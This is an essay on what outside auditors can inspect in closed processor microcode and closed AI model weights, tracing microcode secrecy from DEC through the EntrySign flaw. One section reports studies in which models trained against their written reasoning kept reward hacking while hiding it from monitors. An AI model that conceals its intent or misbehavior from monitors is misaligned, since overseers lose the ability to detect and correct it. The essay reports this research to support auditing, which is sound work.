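# Closed Microcode and Closed Model Weights: What Outside Auditors Are Allowed to Inspect

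## Microcode, model weights and what an audit has to see

Microcode is control code inside a computer processor that carries out complex instructions as sequences of simpler internal steps. The weights of an AI model are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Processor makers encrypt their microcode and publish almost nothing about its format. The developers of the most capable AI models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Both groups do this partly for commercial reasons and partly for security.

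Anyone who relies on a processor with closed microcode or an AI model with closed weights takes the maker's word for much of what is inside. An auditor, an independent party who tests the maker's claims and reports a conclusion, could offer more than the maker's word, but only if the maker shows the auditor enough. Processor makers have been deciding how much to show for longer than AI developers have. The question is whether their record predicts what the developers of closed AI models will allow.

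### What microcode does

A program reaches the processor as a long list of instructions. Each instruction is a short pattern of bits that specifies one operation, such as adding two numbers, copying a value from memory, or jumping elsewhere in the list if the last result was zero. Some instructions are much more elaborate, such as one that moves a whole block of memory.

A processor turns each instruction into electrical signals that drive the right circuits at each tick of the clock. For simple and frequent instructions, fixed circuitry produces the signals directly. For complex ones, the processor follows a stored routine. Each entry in the routine encodes one internal step and points to the next entry, until a marker ends the routine. These routines are the microcode. A program that uses a complex instruction gets a result back, but the result doesn't show which internal steps produced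 it.

The maker fixes the built-in microcode in read-only memory when it manufactures the chip. A microcode update is a file from the maker that overrides parts of this microcode. At start-up, the operating system or the firmware (software supplied with a device that runs beneath the operating system) loads the file into a small writable memory on the chip. The file contains replacement steps and triggers, which mark the points in the built-in microcode where the processor switches to those steps. The replacement steps may check an input or correct a result before the processor returns to the built-in microcode. The writable memory empties when the power goes off, so the machine has to load the update again at every start.

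Modern processors also apply a signature check, a cryptographic test that ensures a device accepts only code its maker has approved. A valid signature shows who approved the file but not what the file does.

### Weights and how training sets them

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights over many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program that runs this arithmetic is fairly short and generic. Most of the differences between models are in the weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers only send text and get text back.

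Developers produce a model's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. The training configuration consists of the data, rewards, penalties, settings and code they use. In reinforcement learning, an especially relevant stage of training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be an ordinary program or another language model. Each attempt is called an episode, and a training run contains a very large number of them. Anything that affects a score may shape the model, and that may include anything the grader has access to. The finished weights reflect all this scoring but contain no log of it.

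### Audits and depths of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technology and claims. The audit ends in an assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures what a system does. A developer might score well on every evaluation and still have made a false statement about how it achieved those scores.

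The usual terms for how much an auditor sees come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a model's choice of words or the activity of some of its internal units. White-box access gives the auditor all of the internals, which for a model means seeing the weights and being free to run any calculation on them, including further training. Gray-box access covers a wide range. At the end closest to white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

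The same terms apply to processors. Someone who runs test programs on a chip and records the results has black-box access to its microcode. If they can also read on-chip counters that track internal events, their access is slightly gray-box. White-box access would mean being able to read the microcode, ideally along with the source code the maker built it from.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any AI audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited and lets the auditor query that system repeatedly. It also notes that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which partly explains why makers limit such access.

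Writers define "white-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues put training data, source code, settings and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the source code and training procedure as white-box but typically leaves out the training data. The glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes the data too. An auditor could therefore have white-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense, with every weight available for analysis, and have no record of how the developer trained the model. It is safer to use the term only for the model's internals and to ask about the records separately.

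### Five things to inspect

Access to the internals is in any case only part of what an outsider might want. To "inspect" microcode or a model can mean any of these:

1. testing its behavior;
2. reading the artifact itself, that is, the microcode or the weights;
3. learning how the maker produced it, from source code and design records or from the training configuration;
4. confirming that the inspected version is the one in use;
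5. publishing the findings.

People tend to forget that versions change. A processor reloads its microcode update at every start, and the file may change between starts. An AI developer can replace the model behind a service without changing the name. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their conditions explicitly and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. One technical aid is attestation, signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running.

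An audit has to be published to reassure anyone other than the maker. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company's board could receive the full text and outsiders a redacted version. Casper and colleagues add that readers need to know what access the auditors had. A report of no problems is weak evidence if the auditors could only send queries, and much stronger if they had access to the weights for a month.

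For each of the five, what have processor makers let uninvited researchers, reviewers under contract and regulators do? Do AI developers set the same limits, or do they have reasons to set different ones? Two claims, one from each industry, show why the answers matter.

### "This update fixes the named flaw and changes nothing else"

Suppose a processor maker issues a microcode update with that statement attached. A tester can partly check the claim about the flaw if the maker has described the flaw well enough for someone to trigger it. The tester runs a program that triggers the flaw, observes the wrong result, loads the update, and runs the program again. This gives real evidence, but only about the ways of triggering the flaw that the tester knows.

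"Changes nothing else" is a claim about everything else the processor does, which is too much to test exhaustively. A single instruction that combines two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10^22 years to test that one instruction in one state of the chip. Tests would miss a change that took effect only for a particular pair of values, or only after a particular run of earlier instructions, unless their designers already suspected it. Queries can reveal failures, but Casper and colleagues point out that, without additional assumptions, a finite number of them cannot guarantee how a black-box system behaves.

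So the auditor has to read the update, which requires a decrypted copy and documentation good enough to interpret it. The triggers are the most useful part, because they show where the update can take control. An instruction that no trigger touches should run as before, unless the update also does something when it loads, such as disabling a feature of the chip. The auditor would also need the built-in microcode around each trigger, since the replacement steps return control to it. Finally, the auditor would need the previous update, because most machines will have been running it and the audit has to identify what changed from that version.

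Source code and build records would help the auditor understand what each altered step is for and check that the file was built from that code. Someone must then link the file to the machines in use, for instance by comparing its cryptographic hash with that of the file the maker distributes. The revision number that a processor reports after loading is weaker evidence because it is only a label the maker assigns.

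A fix often adds a check to an instruction, and the check takes time, so an update can slow the machine down even if it leaves every result unchanged. The maker and the auditor have to agree on whether that slowdown counts as a change before anyone can confirm the claim that the update changes "nothing else".

### "This model's written reasoning was not penalized in training"

Many current AI models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical safeguard in which one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. This safeguard is much less effective if the monitored model has learned to keep incriminating material out of that text.

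OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported in March 2025 that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehavior in place and made models hide their intent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more recent figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended, rose by 26% in relative terms, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

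Behavior testing fails here for a different reason than it does with microcode. If a model's written reasoning shows no sign of misbehavior, there may be none, or the model may have learned in training to leave the signs out, and the text can look the same either way. More queries won't reliably distinguish the two cases, because the claim is about what happened during training, and the model's present behavior is only indirect evidence of that. Reading the weights wouldn't settle the question either, at least with current methods.

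A case at OpenAI shows how much indirect evidence can establish. The company discovered that graders had been able to read models' reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning (RL) for recent models. It argued that this had probably done little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and a measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly accepts the argument but describes a harmful scenario that would fit the same evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those and lost points every time, that would be about 15 episodes in a million (the review prints a figure ten times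 higher). That could be too few to affect either measurement but, in a large enough training run, enough to teach the model to stop mentioning those goals.

The reviewer thought this kind of suppression was unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, but the public evidence could not rule it out. OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, although that information bears directly on the question.

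The training configuration provides better evidence. An auditor would want each grader's instructions and the exact input it received, which would show whether the reasoning was included. The auditor would also need a complete list of training stages, since one forgotten stage could make the claim false, and some assurance that the records are for the model customers now use.

A sincere statement from the developer is no substitute for inspection, because the developer may not know about a fault. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error at Anthropic, another AI developer, exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models. According to the post, reading 100 random samples of the exact input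 to the reward function would likely have caught it. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples all miss the fault is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at the same company affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Reading 100 samples would catch an error that rare at most 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require reading at least about 30,000. The post also suggests an automated test that can run at scale, in which a computer alters the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the score changes.

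As with the update, the wording can hide a dispute. "No grader ever saw the reasoning" is a stronger claim than "no grader penalized it", since a grader may see the reasoning and ignore it, and it is also easier to check. One commenter under the post argued that for tasks such as operating a computer, only completion would have counted, so showing graders the reasoning should have had no effect. The reply was that graders' instructions may well include general rules of conduct, under which an admission of cheating would lower the score.

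Even the stronger statement does not rule out indirect effects. Redwood Research points out that rewards for a model's final output can also affect its reasoning, and that a model trained on text from an older model may pick up that model's habits. To rule out the second effect, an auditor would need the older model's training records too.

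## How processor makers came to keep microcode closed

In the late 1970s, some computer makers documented their microcode and sold customers the tools to write more of it. Intel, by contrast, publishes neither readable microcode updates for its current processors nor a description of the update format.

### Microcode that customers could write

The best-documented case is the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its cabinet had space for an optional "writable control store", a memory for microcode that the owner supplied. This store held 2,048 entries of 96 bits, plus three error-checking bits each, according to DEC's *VAX-11/780 Microprogramming Tools User's Guide* (1982, first published in June 1979). Customers wrote microcode in a symbolic language, then used one DEC program to translate it into bits and another to load it. Ordinary programs could call this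 microcode through an instruction reserved for the purpose.

The guide also specified which bits in each entry control which part of the machine, and a companion manual described that hardware. DEC promoted writing microcode as a way to adapt the machine to particular jobs, not as a way to check DEC's work. But a description detailed enough for writing a machine's microcode is also detailed enough for reading it, and outsiders lack such a description for today's processors.

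DEC let VAX-11/780 customers load their own microcode, but those who did had to support all the DEC software on that machine themselves, according to *VAX-11/780 Microprogramming Tools, Version 3.0*, a DEC product description from February 1987. The VAX-11/725, 730 and 750 also kept their microcode in writable memory, but DEC did not support customers who wanted to write to it, according to a 2000 post on a NetBSD mailing list. Even so, *Introduction to the COMET Microarchitecture* (1980), a guide to the 750, reproduced the microcode for one of the machine's own instructions. It then worked through a newly invented instruction, which it called "unsupported, unasked for, and perhaps unwelcomed".

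Like DEC, Sperry Univac let customers write their own microcode but disclaimed responsibility for what they produced. Its *V70 Series Processors Microprogramming Programmer Reference* (1978) was a tutorial for customers who had never written microcode, with a glossary and worked examples. Either the manufacturer or the user could write microcode for the Nanodata QM-1, and a user could make the machine imitate Intel's 8086 processor.

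These machines were expensive, and their owners were technically skilled. The personal computers that displaced them ran on single-chip processors whose microcode was stored in read-only memory, so customers could not change it. The two practices overlapped for years. DEC was still selling its tools five months after a US judge first ruled that Intel held a valid copyright in its microcode.

### Copyright and the makers of compatible chips

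That ruling came out of a dispute over copying by competitors. Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors powered the first generation of IBM personal computers, and Intel licensed twelve other companies to make them. The Japanese company NEC had been selling bit-for-bit copies since 1981 and agreed to pay for a license in February 1983. It then designed its own chips, the V20 and V30, which ran the same instructions with microcode that NEC said it had written itself. Amid rumors of a copyright suit, NEC sued first, in December 1984, for a declaration that it was not liable for infringement. Intel countersued two months later.

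NEC mainly argued that microcode is part of the computer. US copyright law defines a program as instructions used "in a computer", and NEC contended that nothing could be both used in a computer and a defining part of it. NEC already held a patent license from Intel, and *Intel vs. NEC* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) explained that NEC could have relied on it for the V20 and V30 if the court had treated microcode as hardware.

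On September 22, 1986, Judge William Ingram rejected the argument in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* He saw no difference between writing microcode and writing any other program, and he thought that storing it in read-only memory made no difference. Ingram had not yet decided whether NEC had infringed when NEC learned that he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club. That disqualified him, and the case went to another judge.

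In the final ruling in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, issued in February 1989, Judge William Gray (1989) held that microcode is a computer program and that Intel's copyright registrations were initially valid, but that NEC had not infringed. He also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without the copyright notice that the law then required, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. Ingram had earlier found that 10.3% of the chips lacked a notice, but he excused Intel because it had made a reasonable effort to add the missing notices.

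After Gray's ruling, competitors could still legally make a chip that did the same job as Intel's with independently written microcode. NEC had objected that many of Intel's routines were only a few obvious steps long. Gray replied that anyone could break a poem or a novel into uncreative pieces too, and that the microcode as a whole was original enough. But he accepted that the hardware might determine how a given routine had to be written, and he considered that relevant to whether NEC had copied. To test this for the trial, an engineer who had the hardware but had seen neither company's microcode wrote a version from scratch. According to Tech Monitor, NEC said the result closely resembled Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

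After 1989, Intel could in principle have published its microcode and still sued anyone who copied it. But copyright could not stop a competitor from studying the published microcode, learning how Intel had solved a problem, and writing its own version. A company that wanted to prevent that still needed secrecy. So the case probably didn't cause processor makers to keep microcode closed, though it shows what worried the industry at the time.

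Intel's dispute with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) was about a contract. A 1976 agreement allowed AMD to copy "microcodes contained in Intel microcomputers and peripheral products". As Slater (1992), in *AMD Loses 287 Microcode Case*, pointed out, Intel had no microprocessors with microcode when the two companies signed it. The question was whether "microcomputers" included the chips that came later. The litigation took nearly five years:

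- On April 23, 1990, Intel sued over AMD's version of the 287, a chip that sped up arithmetic. It filed similar suits over the 386 processor in October 1991 and the 486 in April 1993.
- On June 17, 1992, a jury found that AMD had not proved its reading of the contract. AMD's shares lost more than a third of their value, Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1992) reported.
- On April 15, 1993, the judge ordered a new trial because Intel had withheld relevant documents, according to *News & Views* (1993) in the magazine BYTE.
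- In March 1994 a second jury sided with AMD. Slater took this to establish AMD's right to use all Intel microcode.
- On December 30, 1994, the California Supreme Court upheld an arbitrator's award that gave AMD a license to any Intel intellectual property in its 386 chips. The opinion, by Justice Werdegar (1994), in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.*, concerned the powers of arbitrators and did not decide anything about copyright in microcode.

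AMD and Intel settled on January 11, 1995. According to AMD's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Results of Operations and Financial Condition*, AMD received a permanent, royalty-free license to copy the microcode of the 287, 386 and 486. In return, AMD accepted that it had no right to copy any other Intel microcode, including that of the Pentium and its successor, the P6. AMD also paid $58 million for copying some 486 microcode that supported a debugging tool, and Intel paid AMD about $18 million under the arbitrator's award.

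From then on AMD had to write its own microcode for each new generation. It had already started doing so for some 486 models. Slater reported a bug in this microcode that appeared only when one variety of Unix emulated certain others. AMD planned to fix the bug in new chips within 90 days but not to recall the old ones. None of these cases involved a customer who wanted to read microcode.

### The Pentium bug and updates in the field

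In late 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel at first replaced chips only after questioning owners about whether they needed one, then gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked. It set aside $475 million for replacements and for scrapping flawed stock. Microprocessor Report's *Most Significant Bits* (1995) estimated that owners would return about 1.5 million chips, 30% of the Pentiums in use, and that Intel would scrap roughly another 500,000.

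Intel's next design, the P6, went on sale in 1995 as the Pentium Pro and could load microcode updates after it left the factory. AMD added the same ability with its K7 in 1999. Intel had probably planned the update mechanism before the division bug became public, although the bug often gets the credit and did show what a recall costs. A processor takes years to design, and the P6 was far enough along in January 1995 for the settlement with AMD to mention it by name.

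Microcode was writable again, but only by the maker. Pentium Pro customers received a finished file instead of the memory, manual and assembler that VAX customers had been given. The file also created a new problem for Intel, because it had to travel through ordinary distribution channels to millions of machines, and anyone along the way could copy it or try to alter it. Microcode in read-only memory is much harder to get at.

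Processor makers strengthened microcode protection in stages. *CustomProcessingUnit*, by Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, reports that researchers eventually learned to customize the microcode of the Pentium Pro, Pentium II and Pentium III, but that newer processors have much stronger cryptographic protection. AMD said nothing publicly about its update mechanism until outsiders exposed it in 2004. It later began releasing update files openly, and in 2011 it introduced strong cryptographic protection for them.

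Meanwhile, processor makers began using microcode updates for more important work. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues note in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2018) that Intel used them against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let a program read data it should not see. They add that makers increasingly use microcode to build security features, and that some published updates have caused incorrect behavior. Customers cannot check any of this, so they have to trust the maker.

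### What each layer blocks

Today's closure has several layers, and each one stops an outsider from doing something different.

The undocumented format stops people from interpreting microcode even if they have the bits. According to Borrello and colleagues, Intel partly documented the internal steps behind the Pentium Pro's instructions, but for newer processors it has published only how many steps each instruction takes. That number roughly indicates how complex an instruction is, but not what its steps do.

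Encryption stops people from reading the update file. The processor decrypts the update internally, and the decrypted version never leaves the chip. The built-in microcode is a separate obstacle because it comes with the chip, not in a file that customers can download.

The signature check stops anyone, including the machine's owner, from running microcode that the maker has not approved. Customers today therefore cannot run their own microcode, as DEC's customers once could with tools that DEC sold them.

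License terms add a legal barrier. Intel's license for its update files allows people to redistribute them unmodified but forbids reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling them. The license can't physically prevent any of this, and it matters most to companies with lawyers and to researchers who depend on the maker's goodwill, and least to an attacker.

The release notes for microcode updates are also brief. Intel's notes give the affected processors, the old and new revision numbers, and a short reason for the update, often just a reference to a security advisory or the phrase "functional issues". They don't list the instructions that changed, so a tester looking for side effects has little idea where to start.

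Customers can still see quite a lot. The update file has a readable header that lists its revision number, date and compatible processor models. Customers can compare hashes of their copies to detect whether the maker sent some of them a different file under the same name. They can also check the revision number that the processor reports and run their own tests before and after the update, with the limits already described.

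### The case for secrecy

Makers keep microcode closed mainly to protect trade secrets, prevent attacks, and stay free to change their designs. Each reason supports some of the layers better than others.

Security is the strongest reason for keeping microcode closed, but it mostly supports checking signatures on updates rather than encrypting them. An attacker who could load altered microcode would control the machine from beneath the operating system. Borrello and colleagues mention a possible backdoor that would reveal cryptographic keys to a script on a web page. A sound signature check prevents this even if the update is published unencrypted. The maker signs each update with a private key, and the processor checks the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to create one.

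In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to stay secret. Designers of modern ciphers follow this rule, partly because people disagree about how secure a design is until many experts have tried to break it. A secret design doesn't get that testing, and outsiders eventually found a serious flaw in AMD's microcode signature check.

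Encrypted microcode follows the rule less closely than signed microcode does. On Intel's Goldmont chips, the low-power processors that Borrello and colleagues studied, the same secret is used to encrypt and decrypt the file. Every chip must therefore be able to produce that secret, and recovering it from one chip may expose the updates for others of the same design. The private signing key never has to leave Intel, so someone who recovered the decryption secret could read updates but not sign one.

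A maker could therefore keep the signature check and drop the encryption, so that outsiders could read updates but not replace them. However, attackers could compare a new update with the previous one to learn what the maker fixed, and use that against machines whose owners have not yet installed it. Linux maintainers accept this risk with every security fix because their source code is public, but a processor maker might reasonably want to wait some months before publishing a readable version. A readable update would also be more useful to an attacker if the signature check turned out to be weak, which is a reason to get the check right and perhaps to let outsiders examine it first.

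Protecting trade secrets is a better argument for encryption. Microcode shows how a maker has divided work between stored routines and circuits, and copyright would not stop a competitor from borrowing the idea. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this protection is worth. Slater noted that by 1992 Cyrix and C&T had already shown that a processor with independently written microcode could be fully compatible with Intel's. Secrecy therefore did not keep capable competitors out of the market, but it may protect techniques that make one processor faster than another.

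An update would also expose only a small part of the microcode. Goldmont's read-only memory holds up to 7,936 groups of three internal steps, while its writable memory holds up to 128, about 1.6% as many. Disclosing the format would reveal more, because outsiders need it to understand any update and it would also help them read the rest of the microcode.

DEC's experience gives some support to the argument about changing designs. Its user's guide had to include two versions of a sample program, one for machines below a certain hardware revision and one for those above it. The later *VAX-11/785 Microprogramming Tools, Version 3.0* came with a different definition file because the 785 had a different internal design. Customers who write their own microcode will want the next machine to run it, and a maker that promises this gives up some freedom to improve the hardware.

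But this is an argument against supporting microcode that customers write, and a maker can let people read its own microcode without making any such promise. DEC printed a warning at the front of its guide that the information could change without notice. Intel or AMD could publish a format on the same terms and change it with the next processor. Learning each new format would be tedious for auditors, but far easier than working it out from the chip.

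Makers can also keep the public file encrypted and show the readable version to selected reviewers under an agreement. This protects the trade secret, but everyone else has to rely on what the agreement lets those reviewers publish.

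## What researchers have learned about microcode without the makers' help

Most of what the public knows about the microcode of modern processors comes from four pieces of work, published between 2017 and 2025, by researchers whom the makers did not invite. In the first, a researcher ran instructions on ordinary chips and recorded what happened. In each of the other three, a group read or changed microcode through a gap in the maker's protection, so what they saw is poor evidence of what the makers were willing to show.

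### Instructions missing from the manuals

Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, looked for instructions that processors accept but their makers do not document. On x86 processors, the family that includes most Intel and AMD chips, an instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so there are about 1.3 × 10^36 candidates. Domas cut this to about 100 million, or a day of scanning, by skipping bytes that made no difference to how the chip read an instruction. He compared the results with those of a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions. The disassembler was based on the makers' manuals, so he counted an instruction as hidden if the chip accepted it but the disassembler did not recognize it.

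Domas scanned eight systems with chips from Intel, AMD, VIA and Transmeta, and reported hidden instructions on chips from the first three. One group was hidden only because Intel had left it out of its manuals until December 2016. Other people had already worked out what some of the remaining instructions do, but Domas found no record of certain others. On one processor, a single malformed instruction from an ordinary program froze the whole machine. He called this the first such attack in 20 years. He did not name the chip or its maker because he had not finished reporting the flaw to the company.

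This was black-box testing, so a scan can show that an instruction exists but not what its microcode does. The disassemblers used for comparison were also unreliable, since every one Domas tried had bugs.

### Older AMD processors

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2017) was the first published work to explain the meaning of a modern x86 processor's microcode. It studied AMD's K8 and K10 chips, which AMD released in various versions between 2003 and 2013. AMD had barely protected these chips. It scrambled their microcode update files, but the chips did not check for a signature.

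Before Koppe and colleagues, researchers in two studies described how updates reach the chip but could not interpret the microcode in them. The researcher Arrigo Triulzi said at conferences in 2015 and 2016 that he had altered K8 microcode, but he never published the details. Koppe and colleagues worked out enough of the encoding to write their own microcode. One of their programs monitored software as it ran. Others were backdoors, including some that an attacker could trigger from a web page, so malicious microcode is a real danger on an unprotected chip.

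The researchers left the unscrambling method out of their paper for ethical reasons. AMD took no action against them. The group could not decrypt Intel's updates or AMD's newer, better-protected ones. They assumed the newer mechanisms worked similarly but could not check.

In 2018 the same group used its access to the old chips to build defenses in microcode. One helped catch memory errors in programs, and another made the processor's clock less precise, which hampers attacks that rely on timing. The group also used an electron microscope to read K8's built-in microcode from the chip itself. This method gets around encryption of the update file because the built-in microcode is physically present in the silicon, but it is laborious.

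### An Intel update check that held up

Ermolov and colleagues used a flaw in the Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel's products, to put Intel's Goldmont chips into a debugging mode that Intel reserves for itself. They then extracted the microcode and worked out its format. Intel has since patched the flaw.

In 2023 Borrello and colleagues built on this to define the meaning of 8,350 internal steps. They then examined the routine the chip uses to check and install updates, which no independent group had publicly analyzed. They found one minor weakness, in where the chip keeps an update while decrypting it, but tried to exploit it and failed.

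This is about as close as uninvited researchers have come to an audit of microcode. The group read the microcode, tested one of Intel's security claims about it, and published results mostly favorable to Intel. Their study is the best public evidence that the check works, although Intel's license forbids this kind of research.

The evidence covers one low-power design, Goldmont. Researchers adapted the method to Skylake and Kaby Lake, two mainstream Intel generations, but there it opened only the Management Engine, not the processor cores. Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran later used the Goldmont results to build an experimental framework for Linux, again on a chip that researchers had already opened. Intel's patch protects its customers, but it also means that anyone repeating the analysis on a later chip has to find another flaw first.

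### EntrySign

AMD's Zen processors do check microcode signatures, but in 2024 five researchers at Google found that they could make them accept microcode AMD had never approved. They named the flaw EntrySign. Rizzo, Janke and others in the group said that nobody had previously had easy access to custom microcode on a modern high-performance processor.

The error was in how the chip identified a file. A maker usually signs a short fingerprint computed from the file, not the whole file, and the processor recomputes the fingerprint to check that the two match. This works only if nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint, and cryptographers have designed secure hash functions for this purpose. AMD instead used a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect tampering by people who lack it. But someone who has the key can construct different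 files with the same fingerprint.

Every Zen chip had to contain the key to compute the fingerprint. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, includes extracts in which the Google team thought it safe to assume that such a key would eventually leak. TechSpot reported that AMD had in fact been using a published example key since Zen 1. A better key would have delayed forgeries without correcting the design. The chips accepted forged microcode even though AMD's private signing key never leaked.

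As a demonstration, the researchers changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned values they had chosen. An attacker could have guessed any encryption keys that software made from those numbers.

An attacker needs administrator rights to load altered microcode, and the alteration disappears when the machine restarts. On a personal computer this limits the damage, since anyone with those rights can already do almost anything. The risk is greater in a data center, where AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on someone else's server. AMD designed SEV-SNP to keep out even the server's operator, who has administrator rights. AMD acknowledged in its advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*, that malicious microcode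 could destroy both the confidentiality and the integrity of such a machine. Anyone who relies on attestation from these processors, including for AI workloads, therefore also relies on the microcode check.

### How AMD handled the report

Google told AMD about the flaw on September 25, 2024. On December 17, AMD sent a fix to the companies that build computers around its chips and asked them to keep it confidential. Google made a one-off exception to its disclosure policy and waited until February 3, 2025 to announce the flaw. It held back the details for another month so that people could update.

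In January the computer maker Asus revealed the fix early by mentioning it in the release notes for a test version of its firmware. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, wrote on the mailing list that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with" and that he was seeing the patch for the first time. AMD had sent it to computer makers five weeks earlier. Ormandy had helped find the flaw and was well placed to judge whether the fix worked, but he couldn't examine it until Asus disclosed it by mistake.

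AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. It added Zen 5 about a month after the details came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. AMD also said it had received no reports of the attack in any system, and the server maker MiTAC repeated this in *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

The fix replaces the faulty function with a secure hash function, and a separate security processor on the chip installs the new check before the main cores can load anything. AMD lets customers who rent a protected virtual machine see in its attestation report whether the server has the fix, but the report does not let them read the fix itself.

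The fix has been slow to reach machines. It requires a BIOS update (new start-up firmware from the computer's maker), and the operating system cannot supply it alone. Machines without the fix cannot verify AMD's newer microcode, so they also miss later fixes for unrelated flaws. In October 2025 AMD released one last compatible update for some of these machines. Solar Designer (2025), in *Xen Security Notice 2 (CVE-2024-35347) AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, pointed out that they would get nothing after that. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, shows that in April 2026 they were still adapting older releases to handle machines with and without the fix.

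### What has come out since

Researchers began using unpatched Zen machines as research tools. At a conference at the end of 2025, Kollenda described in *The Angry Path to Zen* how his group had read the built-in microcode of a Zen 1 processor, again with an electron microscope. They could work out how some instructions worked and how the chip decrypts its updates. Much of the microcode remained unexplained, and they understood the generations after Zen 2 only to a limited extent.

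*Toward Verifiable Microcode* (2026), a conference talk on Zen 5 updates, aimed to make it possible to verify what an update contains, as an auditor would want to do. It identified the main parts of the update files and offered first guesses about some of the instructions, but it left decryption for later, so verification is still far off.

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that recovers decrypted microcode updates from inside AMD processors. The same attack can expose data from protected virtual machines, so AMD had a strong reason to fix it. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August 12 and planned to give server makers the matching firmware in November, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). If the fix works as intended, it will probably also stop researchers from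 reading the microcode this way.

Old chips are easier to study, and people still work on them. In September 2026, almost 42 years after NEC took its dispute with Intel over the V20 to court, an enthusiast writing an emulator recovered the chip's microcode from a photograph of the silicon. Posch (2026) reported in *Decoding The NEC V20 Microcode ROM* that the work of interpreting the 29,928 bits was nearly finished.

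### How long it took

For three other designs, the first public account of the microcode came years after launch. Intel introduced the 8086 in 1978, according to *How the 8086 processor's microcode engine works* (2022). Feedbagel's *Interactive 8086 Microcode Browser* credits Andrew Jenner with extracting and interpreting the chip's microcode in 2020.

| Processor | Launch | First public account of what its microcode means | Delay in years |
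|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 2020 | 42 |
| AMD K8 | 2003 | 2017 | 14 |
| AMD K10 | about 2008 | 2017 | about 9 |

Zen 1 and Goldmont are harder to place in the table because their microcode became public in pieces. AMD launched Zen 1 in 2017. Google's team published its account of the updates in 2025, and the first reading of the built-in microcode followed at the end of that year. Goldmont dates from 2016, and outsiders could read its microcode by 2023 at the latest.

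The delays seem to be shrinking, but the third column has dates only for processors whose microcode someone has managed to work out. There is no public account of the microcode in Intel's current Core and Xeon processors, which run most of its customers' laptops and servers. Only fragments are public for AMD's Zen 5, and nothing is public for Zen 6, whose desktop versions had not yet been released in early December 2026 (Borja, 2026, *Leaked AMD Zen 6 'Olympic Ridge' overclocking features reveal per-chiplet control*). Customers will usually have replaced a new machine before anyone can tell them what its microcode does.

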